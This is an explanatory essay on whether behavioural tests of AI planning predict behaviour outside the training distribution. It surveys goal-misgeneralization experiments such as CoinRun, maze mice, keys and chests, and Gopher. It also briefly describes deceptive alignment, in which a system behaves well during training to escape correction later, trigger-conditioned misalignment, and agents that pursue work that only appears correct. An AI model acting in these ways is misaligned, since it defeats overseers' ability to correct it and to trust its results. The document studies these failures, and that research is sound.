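# Whether behavioural evidence of AI planning supports predictions outside the training distribution

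## The question and the two kinds of evidence

Many AI systems behave as though they plan. A chess program gives up a piece and wins the game ten moves later. An agent built on a language model splits an assignment into steps and changes course when one of them fails. Planning means forming possible sequences of future actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on the result. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require all three, so a system that makes plans but ignores them when it acts does not count. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, also required an explicit world model, a component that represents how the environment responds to actions. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences in some way. A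 world model can also be implicit, spread through a network that has no part built for the purpose.

People who build, buy or regulate such a system have to predict what it will do in settings where nobody has watched it. For example, a hospital manager may want a robot that has planned sensible delivery routes in every warehouse where its makers ran it. The warehouses make up the robot's training distribution, which is the range of situations it learned in and how often each occurred. The hospital is outside this distribution because its situations differ in kind (patients on trolleys) or in frequency (swing doors everywhere). Before the robot is used there, someone has to predict whether it will plan in the same way and toward the same goals.

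Behavioural evidence is whatever an observer learns from a system's inputs, outputs and actions without looking inside it, such as test scores, route logs and transcripts. Mechanistic evidence concerns how the system produces its behaviour. It comes from the system's internals, which consist of the architecture, the weights (the numbers that training sets) and the activations (the numbers that the network computes as it runs). Researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, to read a given piece of information from the activations. They also change the activations to see whether the behaviour changes as their hypothesis predicts. Knowledge of how the system learned is a further source of evidence, since the data, the reward and the learning algorithm all limit what it can have learned.

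Some researchers think that only mechanistic evidence can support predictions outside the training distribution. Others think that a pattern in behaviour generalises well enough once it has held across sufficiently varied conditions.

### Competence and goals

We can ask whether the robot will still plan competently in the hospital, and what goal it will plan for. If it stops dead at the swing doors, that is a capability failure, because it no longer acts competently for any goal. Suppose instead that every warehouse had its charging point beside the delivery desk. The robot may then have learned to head for the charging point, a proxy goal that matches the intended goal in training but may not elsewhere. In a hospital with chargers in the basement, a robot with this goal would carry the medicines there quickly and skilfully. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills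 out of distribution but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. Similarly, an agent that had learned the video game CoinRun ran past the coin it was meant to collect.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard toy case. An agent learns to find its way through mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things would therefore earn the same reward in every training maze. In new mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors, the agent may go reliably to the doors, or just as reliably to the red objects. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the same observed behaviour is compatible with several inner processes or goals that would lead to different actions elsewhere.

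The agent's behaviour in a single maze with a blue door and a red vase would show which goal it is pursuing. The example therefore counts only against behavioural evidence from situations in which the rival goals lead to the same behaviour. The difficulty is that someone has to think of a test that distinguishes them.

### Four kinds of shift

A shift is a change from the training distribution to new situations. Four kinds of shift recur in the literature, and a system may perform well under one kind and fail under another.

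- Larger problems. A route-finder that learned on small grids gets a big one.
- Broken correlations. Two features that always went together in training separate, as redness and doors do in the maze.
- Inputs that someone has searched for because they cause failure. An opponent plays a game program thousands of times until a position turns up that the program mishandles.
- Changed stakes. An agent that has only ever handled practice accounts gets control of real money, or of the software that monitors it.

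In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found effects of the first two sorts in one agent. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B steer through grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and compared each move with the best available one. The share of optimal moves fell steadily as the grids grew and as walls filled them. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no statistically significant difference. They then blocked the way with a locked door and put a key elsewhere on the grid, and the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key.

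Nobody can say exactly where a language model's training distribution ends, so calling these grids out of distribution is a guess, but the results are still informative. Larger grids made the agent less competent, while the useless key distracted it from the goal, perhaps because keys in games and stories are nearly always worth having. Both results came from observing the agent's behaviour in fairly careful tests.

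### The case for predicting from behaviour

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) gives the best-known defence of predicting a system's behaviour without knowledge of its internals. It sets out three strategies for predicting a chess computer's next move. The physical stance is to trace the machine's electrical states using the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that the machine works as designed and follow the program through. The intentional stance is to treat the machine as a rational agent, credit it with the information and goals it ought to have, and expect the move that best serves those goals. Dennett argued that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict by following the program, and that an opponent did better to ask what a good player would do.

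His example of a mouse bears directly on new situations. The mouse sees a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict that it will go to the cheese without knowing what mazes it has run before.

A decade later Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compared the predictions of an ordinary person with those of a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. Mrs Gardner learns by telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The ordinary person predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after working out details such as how the car brakes at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. Beliefs and goals form a pattern that holds however such details turn out, and someone who tracked only the details would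 miss it. Similarly, a neural network's billions of weights don't give us a forecast of its behaviour until somebody finds a description at the right level. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, start from a similar case. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce, and from that description we can anticipate how bears will act as the climate warms. They then prove limits on such inferences.

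Attributing a goal to something is useful only when it yields predictions that could have failed. One objection to the method is that it works too easily. For example, we could explain why a lectern stays put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replied that this attribution predicts nothing we did not already know.

Dennett also argued that rich behaviour constrains what lies inside. The states of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As the thermostat gains eyes that recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel, fewer other interpretations of its states fit. By this argument, a long and varied record of competent behaviour is itself evidence about the internals, because few inner processes could have produced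 it. This is the strongest argument on the behavioural side, and its strength depends on how varied the record is.

Dennett acknowledged that predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as rational presumes good design, so the method fails where the design has weaknesses. Predicting what an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium will do, for example, requires physics. For animals, natural selection justifies the presumption, since it has adapted them to respond well to at least the more common events in their surroundings. Training similarly justifies it for an AI system, but only over the training distribution. The justification is therefore weakest outside that distribution, where forecasters most need it.

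### The case for looking inside

Also in 1981, the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that does not think but can answer sensibly whatever a judge types to it during an hour's conversation by teletype. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so a large team could in principle list every string in which one party's half of the conversation makes sense. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence in that string. After the judge replies, it looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine has, in Block's phrase, "the intelligence of a toaster", because the intelligence in its answers is that of the people who wrote the list. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends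 partly on how the system produces it. A reply to him, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to a deficiency in its linguistic behaviour.

Block estimated that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour of conversation contains a hundred sentences. His machine's lookup table would therefore need 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. This size does not weaken his argument, which attacked a definition of intelligence and needed only a logically possible counterexample. A forecaster needs more than logical possibility, because the systems whose behaviour we want to predict exist and none of them contains such a table.

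A less ambitious version survives the objection. Block suggested that a machine built to do only as well as most people in such a test might combine a modest stock of stored conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's early program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. The realistic counterpart is a neural network full of memorised cases and rules of thumb, and its test scores might match a planner's.

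Critics of Block also pointed out that his machine works only for a test whose length the programmers know in advance. He answered that people have an upper limit too, since they die. That may be a fair reply about the nature of intelligence, but it doesn't solve the problem for prediction. After a sixty-minute test, a person can carry on talking, while a machine built for that test has no stored replies left. An observer with only the transcript could not have told whether the conversation would continue.

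The forum post *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and online by March 2021, is an early statement of the distinction in AI research. It calls an agent behaviourally goal-directed if attributing goals to it predicts its actions better than other explanations do. An agent is mechanistically goal-directed if one can separate its internals into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. For example, a program that solves mazes may use good heuristics, or it may search depth-first, following each path to its end and backing up when it fails. The post conjectures that the two criteria will coincide when the goals are complicated enough and the environments diverse enough, which is close to Dennett's point about the thermostat.

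A commenter on the post objected that the two maze-solvers do not behave alike, because they agree only on the mazes used in training and testing. If they agreed on every maze, the commenter argued, the difference inside them would not matter. Block would reject the last claim, but it seems right for anyone interested in prediction. It makes mechanistic evidence valuable to the extent that it lets us predict behaviour in mazes nobody has tried.

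Arghal and colleagues give two reasons why behavioural tests may not reveal a system's goals. A system may consistently fail a test because it lacks the ability, even if it has the goal. A system with other goals may also behave as its designers intend, or deliberately fail a test, because doing so serves those goals.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes problems with both behavioural and mechanistic evidence. Behaviour may not reveal a goal, since a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wanders at random look the same in a maze without cheese. Looking inside a system does not settle how finely to describe its goal, such as whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Researchers who probe for goals also train a classifier on examples of goal-directed systems and hope that it generalises, so a probe may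 give wrong results outside its own training distribution. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A forecaster does not need an objective measure, because the only distinctions that matter to a forecast are those that would change what the system does in the new setting.

### What training history adds

Hubinger and colleagues use a mechanistic definition, calling a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the search. A learning algorithm can produce a network that is itself an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one the programmers rewarded. They expect such a network to pursue its own objective outside the training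 distribution, because it computes its actions from that objective.

They also ask when training would produce a planner at all, and their answer uses neither behaviour nor internals. Let P be the optimisation that training supplies, in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate solutions. Let N be the number of situations that each need their own way of acting, x the optimisation that the finished system does for itself in the situation before it, and f(x) what training must spend to produce a system capable of that. Each situation then gets

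(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in all. Training has to spread its remaining effort over all N situations, while the system's own search applies in full to whichever one it is in. If, to invent a figure, each bit of search costs ten bits of training, so that f(x) = 10x, then more search pays as soon as N exceeds 10. Diverse training should therefore favour planners. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and it is no more than that.

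Architecture matters too, because a model that learns the right output for each input separately, as Block's machine does in effect, can never be an optimizer. Pressure toward short programs favours optimizers, since a general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than every turn of one very long maze. These facts help a forecaster judge how likely a system with good test scores is to be a bag of tricks, but they help less with identifying its goals. Inspecting the training mazes can show that all the doors were red, and therefore which goals the reward failed to distinguish, but not which of those goals the agent acquired.

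### Why arguments about catastrophic risk raise the question

The most serious warnings about AI concern systems that plan competently toward wrong goals in situations that have not yet occurred. Such a system's skill carries over to the new situation, but its goal does not. An incompetent system with a bad goal does limited harm, and designers have a chance to correct a bad goal that shows up in testing.

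Hubinger and colleagues describe an extreme case, which they call deceptive alignment. A capable system learns what its training rewards and does it as a means to some other end, so during training it acts just as a well-behaved system would. After training, it may reach a point where nobody can correct it any longer. Before that point, an observer with only a behavioural record could not distinguish the two systems. Unlike in the blue door case, it may be impossible to run the test that would distinguish them, because, according to some of these arguments, no rehearsal can reproduce the real opportunity without the real danger.

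The 2019 paper argued that dangerous mesa-optimizers were possible. It suggested that the machine-learning systems of the day did not produce them, and it did not estimate how likely later systems were to do so.

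## The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that an agent could keep its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong goal, though their maze examples were hypothetical. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first circulated in 2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues presented what they describe as the first real examples.

Langosco and colleagues' best-known agent plays CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the level. Nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few routes. The researchers trained a neural network on 100,000 levels over 200 million time steps, with only the pixels on the screen as input. In every training level the coin lay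 at the far right, next to a wall.

For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. It earned its reward if and only if it collected the coin, so a badly specified reward didn't cause the failure. Papers about far more capable AI, such as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), therefore still use the case in their arguments.

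An observer with only the training record would have predicted that the agent would collect coins. The agent had succeeded in a great many different layouts, but the coin was in the same place in all of them. The layouts differed only in how hard the coin was to reach.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed visible coins less often than that, so the coin may have influenced it slightly. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with their own agents, which earned nearly identical rewards whether the coin was visible or invisible.

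Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, increasing the share of levels in which the coin was in a random place. Agents trained with random coins in just 2% of levels ran past the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced this further. An agent that only ran to the end would have lost points in those levels, so training could favour agents that went for the coin.

### Moving right or moving to the wall

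At least three goals would have earned full reward in training: reaching the coin, reaching the wall beside it, and going as far right as possible. Moving the coin showed that the first goal did not describe the agent's behaviour, but it did not distinguish between the other two, because an agent that keeps going right ends up at the wall.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was aiming for the end wall or just moving right by making the wall permeable. An agent that aimed for the wall should have stopped there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

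They also examined the agent's critic. In this kind of reinforcement learning, an actor network chooses actions and a critic estimates future reward, which the training algorithm uses to improve the actor. They collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of which pixels most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, although the coin may still have had some influence.

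In a typical run with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor then moved the agent through it. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxy goals, and Langosco and colleagues called the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

This result should worry anyone who hopes to read an agent's goal from its internals. The critic is the part of the network that most resembles a record of what the agent values. A forecaster who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have predicted that the agent stops at the wall, and would have been wrong every time. Making the wall permeable, a purely behavioural test, showed that the agent keeps going.

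Other work on the agent's internals fits its behaviour better. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Their results suggested that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The coin was always on the right in training, so seeing it gave the agent no extra information. If the agent did not represent the coin, it did not see the coin and choose to pursue something else, and it would have had no internal signal that the coin had moved.

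Even "move right" is only the simplest description that fits every test so far. These experiments don't show what the agent would do in a level that ran from right to left.

### Mazes, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in an agent trained as a mouse in mazes. In one version, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they put it somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

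A second version removed position as a clue. In training, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random place in the maze. In the test, the maze held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to go by colour or by shape. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the path to the gem ran through the red line. The training data fit both seeking yellow objects and seeking lines, so the agent misgeneralized only if the designers wanted it to seek lines.

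In the last of these environments, the agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which show how many it is carrying. Collecting keys, the proxy goal, was a means to the intended goal, and the agent kept pursuing it after it had stopped being useful. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in grids showed a milder form of the same fault when it went to fetch a key in a maze with no door.

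Langosco and colleagues think that an agent learns a proxy goal only if two conditions hold. Training must be varied enough to produce real skills, since otherwise the agent memorises sequences of actions and fails elsewhere. Something must also correlate with the reward in training but not later. These conditions are easy to meet, but they do not guarantee that the agent will learn a proxy goal. Which goal it acquires depends on what is easier to learn with the given network and training algorithm. "Go right" is probably easier to learn from pixels than "find the small yellow object".

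### Testing for a goal

So far "competent" has meant that a person watching the agent would call it competent. Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal definition, using a method called agents and devices that Laurent Orseau and others proposed in 2018. The method compares two explanations of a system's trajectory, which is its sequence of states and actions. One is that the system is an agent, which acts to achieve a goal, and the other is that it is a device, which follows a fixed rule linking its observations to its actions.

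Write τ for the trajectory. For each possible goal R, one calculates how probable τ would be if the system were pursuing R, and then averages over all the goals, weighting each by its plausibility beforehand. The same calculation over all the fixed rules d gives the rival figure:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · w(R), summed over goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · w(d), summed over rules d

A system has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is, on average, larger than p_device for its behaviour there. If it earns little reward but p_device is larger, meaning that the fixed rules explain its behaviour better, its capabilities have failed to generalize.

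The researchers tried this on a 20 by 20 grid, where any accessible square could be the goal. The devices could react only to the kind of cell directly in front of them. The researchers generated four kinds of path by rule. The first kind takes the shortest route to a goal in its usual place. A misgeneralizing path leads to the goal's old place after the goal has moved. A capability-failure path starts at an unfamiliar square and wanders at random unless it crosses the one memorised route. A robust path leads to the goal wherever it is.

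| Kind of path | Surprise if an agent | Surprise if a device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual goal position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability an explanation gives the path, so lower surprise means a better explanation. The method classed the misgeneralizing path as an agent's as confidently as it did the robust path, and it classed the wandering path as a device's.

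This shows that the distinction between the two failures can be made precise without looking inside the system. It does not show that the method works on real agents, since the researchers wrote the paths themselves. They also acknowledge that in large environments it is hard to say beforehand which goals are plausible, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable. The method is also of limited use for forecasting because it needs trajectories from the new environment. Applied to training trajectories, it would give the same result for an agent that pursues the goal and one that heads for the place where the goal usually is.

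Shah and colleagues define the failure more loosely, so that it covers systems outside reinforcement learning. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning is enough to make it perform the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if we can view it as performing the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting but its behaviour there is consistent only with some other goal. They took the idea from Dennett's intentional stance, and they do not require the model to represent a goal internally.

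Goals and capabilities can be hard to separate in systems that plan explicitly. Some planning agents propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the distinction between goals and capabilities as a sensible abstraction from the behavioural standpoint, but notes that judging a target already takes ability, so a better estimator of what is reachable reduces failures of both kinds. If a planner's estimate of reward is biased, however, improving its model of how the world responds to actions may only help it plan more competently toward the wrong goal, according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022).

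### Following the wrong guide

A weakness of the examples above is that researchers built the environments to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues also found a case in an agent that others had trained for a different purpose. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from one episode to the next. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner bot that knows the order is often present but may disappear at some point. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the order after the bot had gone.

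Shah and colleagues replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent observes its past reward, so a sensible agent would follow the anti-expert at first, notice that it was losing reward, and start to explore. Instead the agent kept following the anti-expert, steering well but losing more and more reward, and did far worse than an agent that moves at random.

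The researchers also turned the agent's view upside down. The agent then got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. A stuck agent would usually score about 0 or 1. The other failure was so damaging because the agent was still competent.

With good guides, an agent that learns the order from others and one that follows whoever is there behave alike, as the door-seeker and the red-seeker did in Hubinger's mazes. The difference showed when the guide was bad. Shah and colleagues caution that they chose many of their examples because they showed the failure, so the examples are little evidence of how often it happens.

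### What the inside of a maze network added

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of the internals of one of these agents. It examines a network of 3.5 million parameters that Langosco and colleagues had trained to control a mouse in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares.

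Mini and colleagues first studied the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes, focusing on the "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner divide. A simple statistical model correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The model used three measurements: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two. Straight-line distance improved the predictions even after allowing for the number of steps. It would not affect a mouse that only weighed up how far it had to walk, and the researchers concluded that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit of it.

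They then examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. By eye, they found eleven channels that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced their activations with those from a different maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the action mostly, though not only, by tracking the cheese.

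They could also steer the mouse by setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value, which often sent it toward the corresponding part of the maze even when the real cheese was elsewhere. This did not work everywhere, and it worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top right corner. Changing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of finding cheese that they did not identify.

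Another experiment examined the competition between the two goals. Researchers recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and subtracted the difference, the "cheese vector", while the network ran. The mouse then often behaved as though there were no cheese. Adding the vector had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner made the mouse more likely to go there, and subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector together produced both effects, which suggests that the network represents the two goals at least partly separately.

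This work showed that the mouse, unlike the CoinRun agent as Trinh and colleagues describe it, represents the object it was meant to pursue, and that a competing tendency sometimes overrides that pursuit. Knowing this is useful for correcting the agent. The work also allowed predictions about how the mouse would behave when its network's activations were altered, a situation no maze could produce, and many of them were correct. But the 82.4% figure for predicting where the mouse will go in a new maze came from observing its behaviour.

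### Two readings of the evidence

Mini and colleagues conclude that behavioural analysis can mislead, and that understanding a system's goals from its internal workings should help to predict its behaviour in new settings. On this reading, CoinRun is a warning, because the agent's near-perfect record in a large and varied set of levels supported a false prediction. Testing it on more levels of the same sort would have made observers more confident without making their predictions more accurate.

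On the other reading, the problem was the choice of levels, which all had the coin in its usual place. Once the researchers moved the coin, a few runs showed that it did not matter to the agent, and when they opened the wall, they learned that the wall didn't matter either. They discovered each proxy goal in this section by changing the environment and watching the agent. The critic's estimate, the one internal quantity that looked like a goal, suggested the wrong one.

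I think the second reading fits these cases better. The main question is whether a forecaster can tell in advance which features to vary. In CoinRun, anyone who looked at a dozen training levels would have noticed that the coin was always at the end. Shah and colleagues point out that this is much harder outside games, because many features of the world stay constant throughout training. They imagine an AI scheduler that learned to arrange its user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants during it, when she wants video calls. Nobody testing the scheduler beforehand would have thought to include a pandemic.

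Examining a network's internals only partly solves the problem. Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels because they knew to look for cheese. If the mouse had been using a feature no one had thought of, they might have missed it in the activations too. Internal evidence can still reveal that an agent relies on a feature before anyone builds an environment that separates that feature from the goal. The next section covers proofs about how much behaviour can establish in principle.

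### How much variety is enough

The 2% result suggests that a small change to training may be enough to fix the problem. Shah and colleagues similarly found that an agent trained with coins placed at random in the rightmost 20% of each level could cope with coins anywhere. They also report a case where training lacked only longer episodes. An agent on a grid gathers apples, which earn reward, while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. Agents trained in episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them. In episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. The environment had not changed, but the agents had created a new situation by destroying the monsters. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained in episodes of 200.

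Later work shows that the required share varies a good deal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) first explains why a small share may not be enough. Let α be the fraction of training levels in which the proxy goal and the true goal call for different behaviour, and scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose that it can produce any agent whose average score is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can produce the agent with the wrong goal. That agent may then do very badly after a shift to levels that mostly distinguish the goals.

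They tested this in three grid mazes modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues, with α between 0.00001 and 0.1. Ordinary training draws levels at random from a fixed mixture. In the maze where the proxy was the corner that usually held the cheese, and in keys and chests, it produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% figure from CoinRun therefore does not apply to every environment.

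Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. A second process, the adversary, searches for these levels. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so such levels become common in training even if they were rare at first. In theory, an agent that sees the whole level could play every level optimally, so a worst-case regret of zero is possible, and an agent within ε of that is guaranteed to lose at most ε on any mixture of levels.

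In practice, the method falls short of the theorem because the adversary is imperfect. In the corner maze, all versions of the method avoided the wrong goal at α = 1%, while ordinary training did not. The strongest version, which edits existing levels and calculates the best possible score exactly, avoided the wrong goal in all three mazes at every positive α. A version that had to estimate the best possible score from experience did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests maze. If the training levels never separate the goals, the method works only when the adversary can edit a level into one that does. The method also assumes that the reward remains correct in these rare levels.

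I find this the most useful remedy for a forecaster too. Nobody has to name the proxy goal beforehand, because the search needs only a score and a wide enough space of levels. Running the same search on a finished agent would test its behaviour and partly answer the objection that someone must first think of the right variation. The search cannot help if the simulator cannot produce the relevant variation.

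### Predicting from the training history

The agent in Langosco's gem experiment went by colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such choices from training alone. They trained 298 agents in mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second goal, and some had a distracting object in the maze. After training, Brown and Young presented each agent with all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that no agent had met as a goal.

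The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs. Behaviour in some new situations was therefore a good guide to behaviour in others of the same sort.

To predict the choices without watching the agent at all, they assume that it places a value on each feature and that an object's value is the sum over its features. Training on a goal g raises these values until the goal itself reaches a certain value V(g). If the agent starts with no preferences, another object x ends up with the value

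V(x) = V(g) · (x · SSᵀg) / (g · SSᵀg)

Here x and g are lists of features, and the matrix S describes how quickly the network learns each feature and how much it confuses them with each other. Suppose that S gives shape twice the weight of colour and that the network doesn't confuse the two. After training on a red cross, a black cross gets 4/5 of the goal's value and a red ring gets 1/5, so the agent will usually choose the black cross.

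Brown and Young fitted a model with one set of 57 numbers to all their agents. It predicted better than the alternatives they tried, and when fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. Goals from the first stage persisted after the second. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. They also used only one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze.

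In their mazes shape generally counted for more than colour, whereas Langosco's agent favoured colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. Both experiments used convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. A rule such as "colour wins" therefore fails to carry over even between two maze experiments, and the numbers in S have to come from observing similar agents.

### Goal misgeneralization in language models

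Shah and colleagues gave an early example with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Their prompt contained ten sample conversations in which the model works out an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. The model did well with one or three unknowns. With none, it asked redundant questions, such as what the value of 6 was, before answering, although the prompt told it to answer once it knew all the values. It behaved as if the goal were to ask at least one question first. Tests with only one or three unknowns would have suggested that the model had understood the task.

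Their other language-model example is less clear. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a shop. Perhaps it had learned from harmless questions to be informative and did the same with harmful ones. But during training OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, in which case nothing misgeneralized. An observer who sees only the answer, and not the training feedback, cannot tell which explanation is right.

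Brown and Young's result about persisting goals is relevant to language models because developers now train them in several stages. Brown and Young cite experiments in which further training on a narrow task made a model misaligned much more broadly, and a 2026 study in which, after common remedies, such misalignment appeared only when the context contained particular triggers. A test without those triggers would find nothing wrong, much as a CoinRun test finds nothing wrong when the coin is at the end.

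*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agentic systems fail, describes a plausible proxy goal for agents that carry out long tasks, which is to produce work that appears correct. Training on human or automated feedback may reward such work, and over a long task even a small difference between it and correct work can affect many later actions before anyone notices. A test for this goal would use tasks in which a wrong result looks more convincing than the right one. There is little evidence that remedies work. Process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, have mostly been shown to work on mathematics, where people can check each step separately. Those results do not show that process reward models would detect an agent that takes sound steps toward the wrong goal.

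## What can be proved about predicting an agent from its behaviour

The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun learned what the agent was pursuing by watching it in the new situation. Often nobody can run such a test, and a forecaster has only a record of the agent's behaviour in familiar settings. We can idealise this problem by assuming an observer has unlimited data on an agent's behaviour in some environments, then working out which actions in other environments fit those data. Bellot and colleagues did this for agents that choose the best action according to their own model of the world. They proved that past behaviour narrows down what such an agent will do in a new environment, to a degree that depends on how that environment differs from the old ones.

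### Causal models and grounded agents

The proofs use structural causal models, which list the variables in a situation and give a rule for computing each one from other variables and unobserved background factors. One rule might make a pavement wet if it has rained or a cleaning lorry has passed, and another might make people slip when the pavement is wet. If someone hoses the pavement down, we replace the rule for wetness with the constant value "wet" and keep the other rules, so more people slip but the weather stays the same. We could not work this out just from records of how often rain, wet pavements and falls occur together. In this framework, a shift is a change to one or more rules.

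Bellot and colleagues also represent the agent's world model as a causal model, without claiming that the agent stores anything like a list of rules. A belief is any probability that follows from this model. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its beliefs. Utility is a number between 0 and 1, such as a training signal, that the observer can also record.

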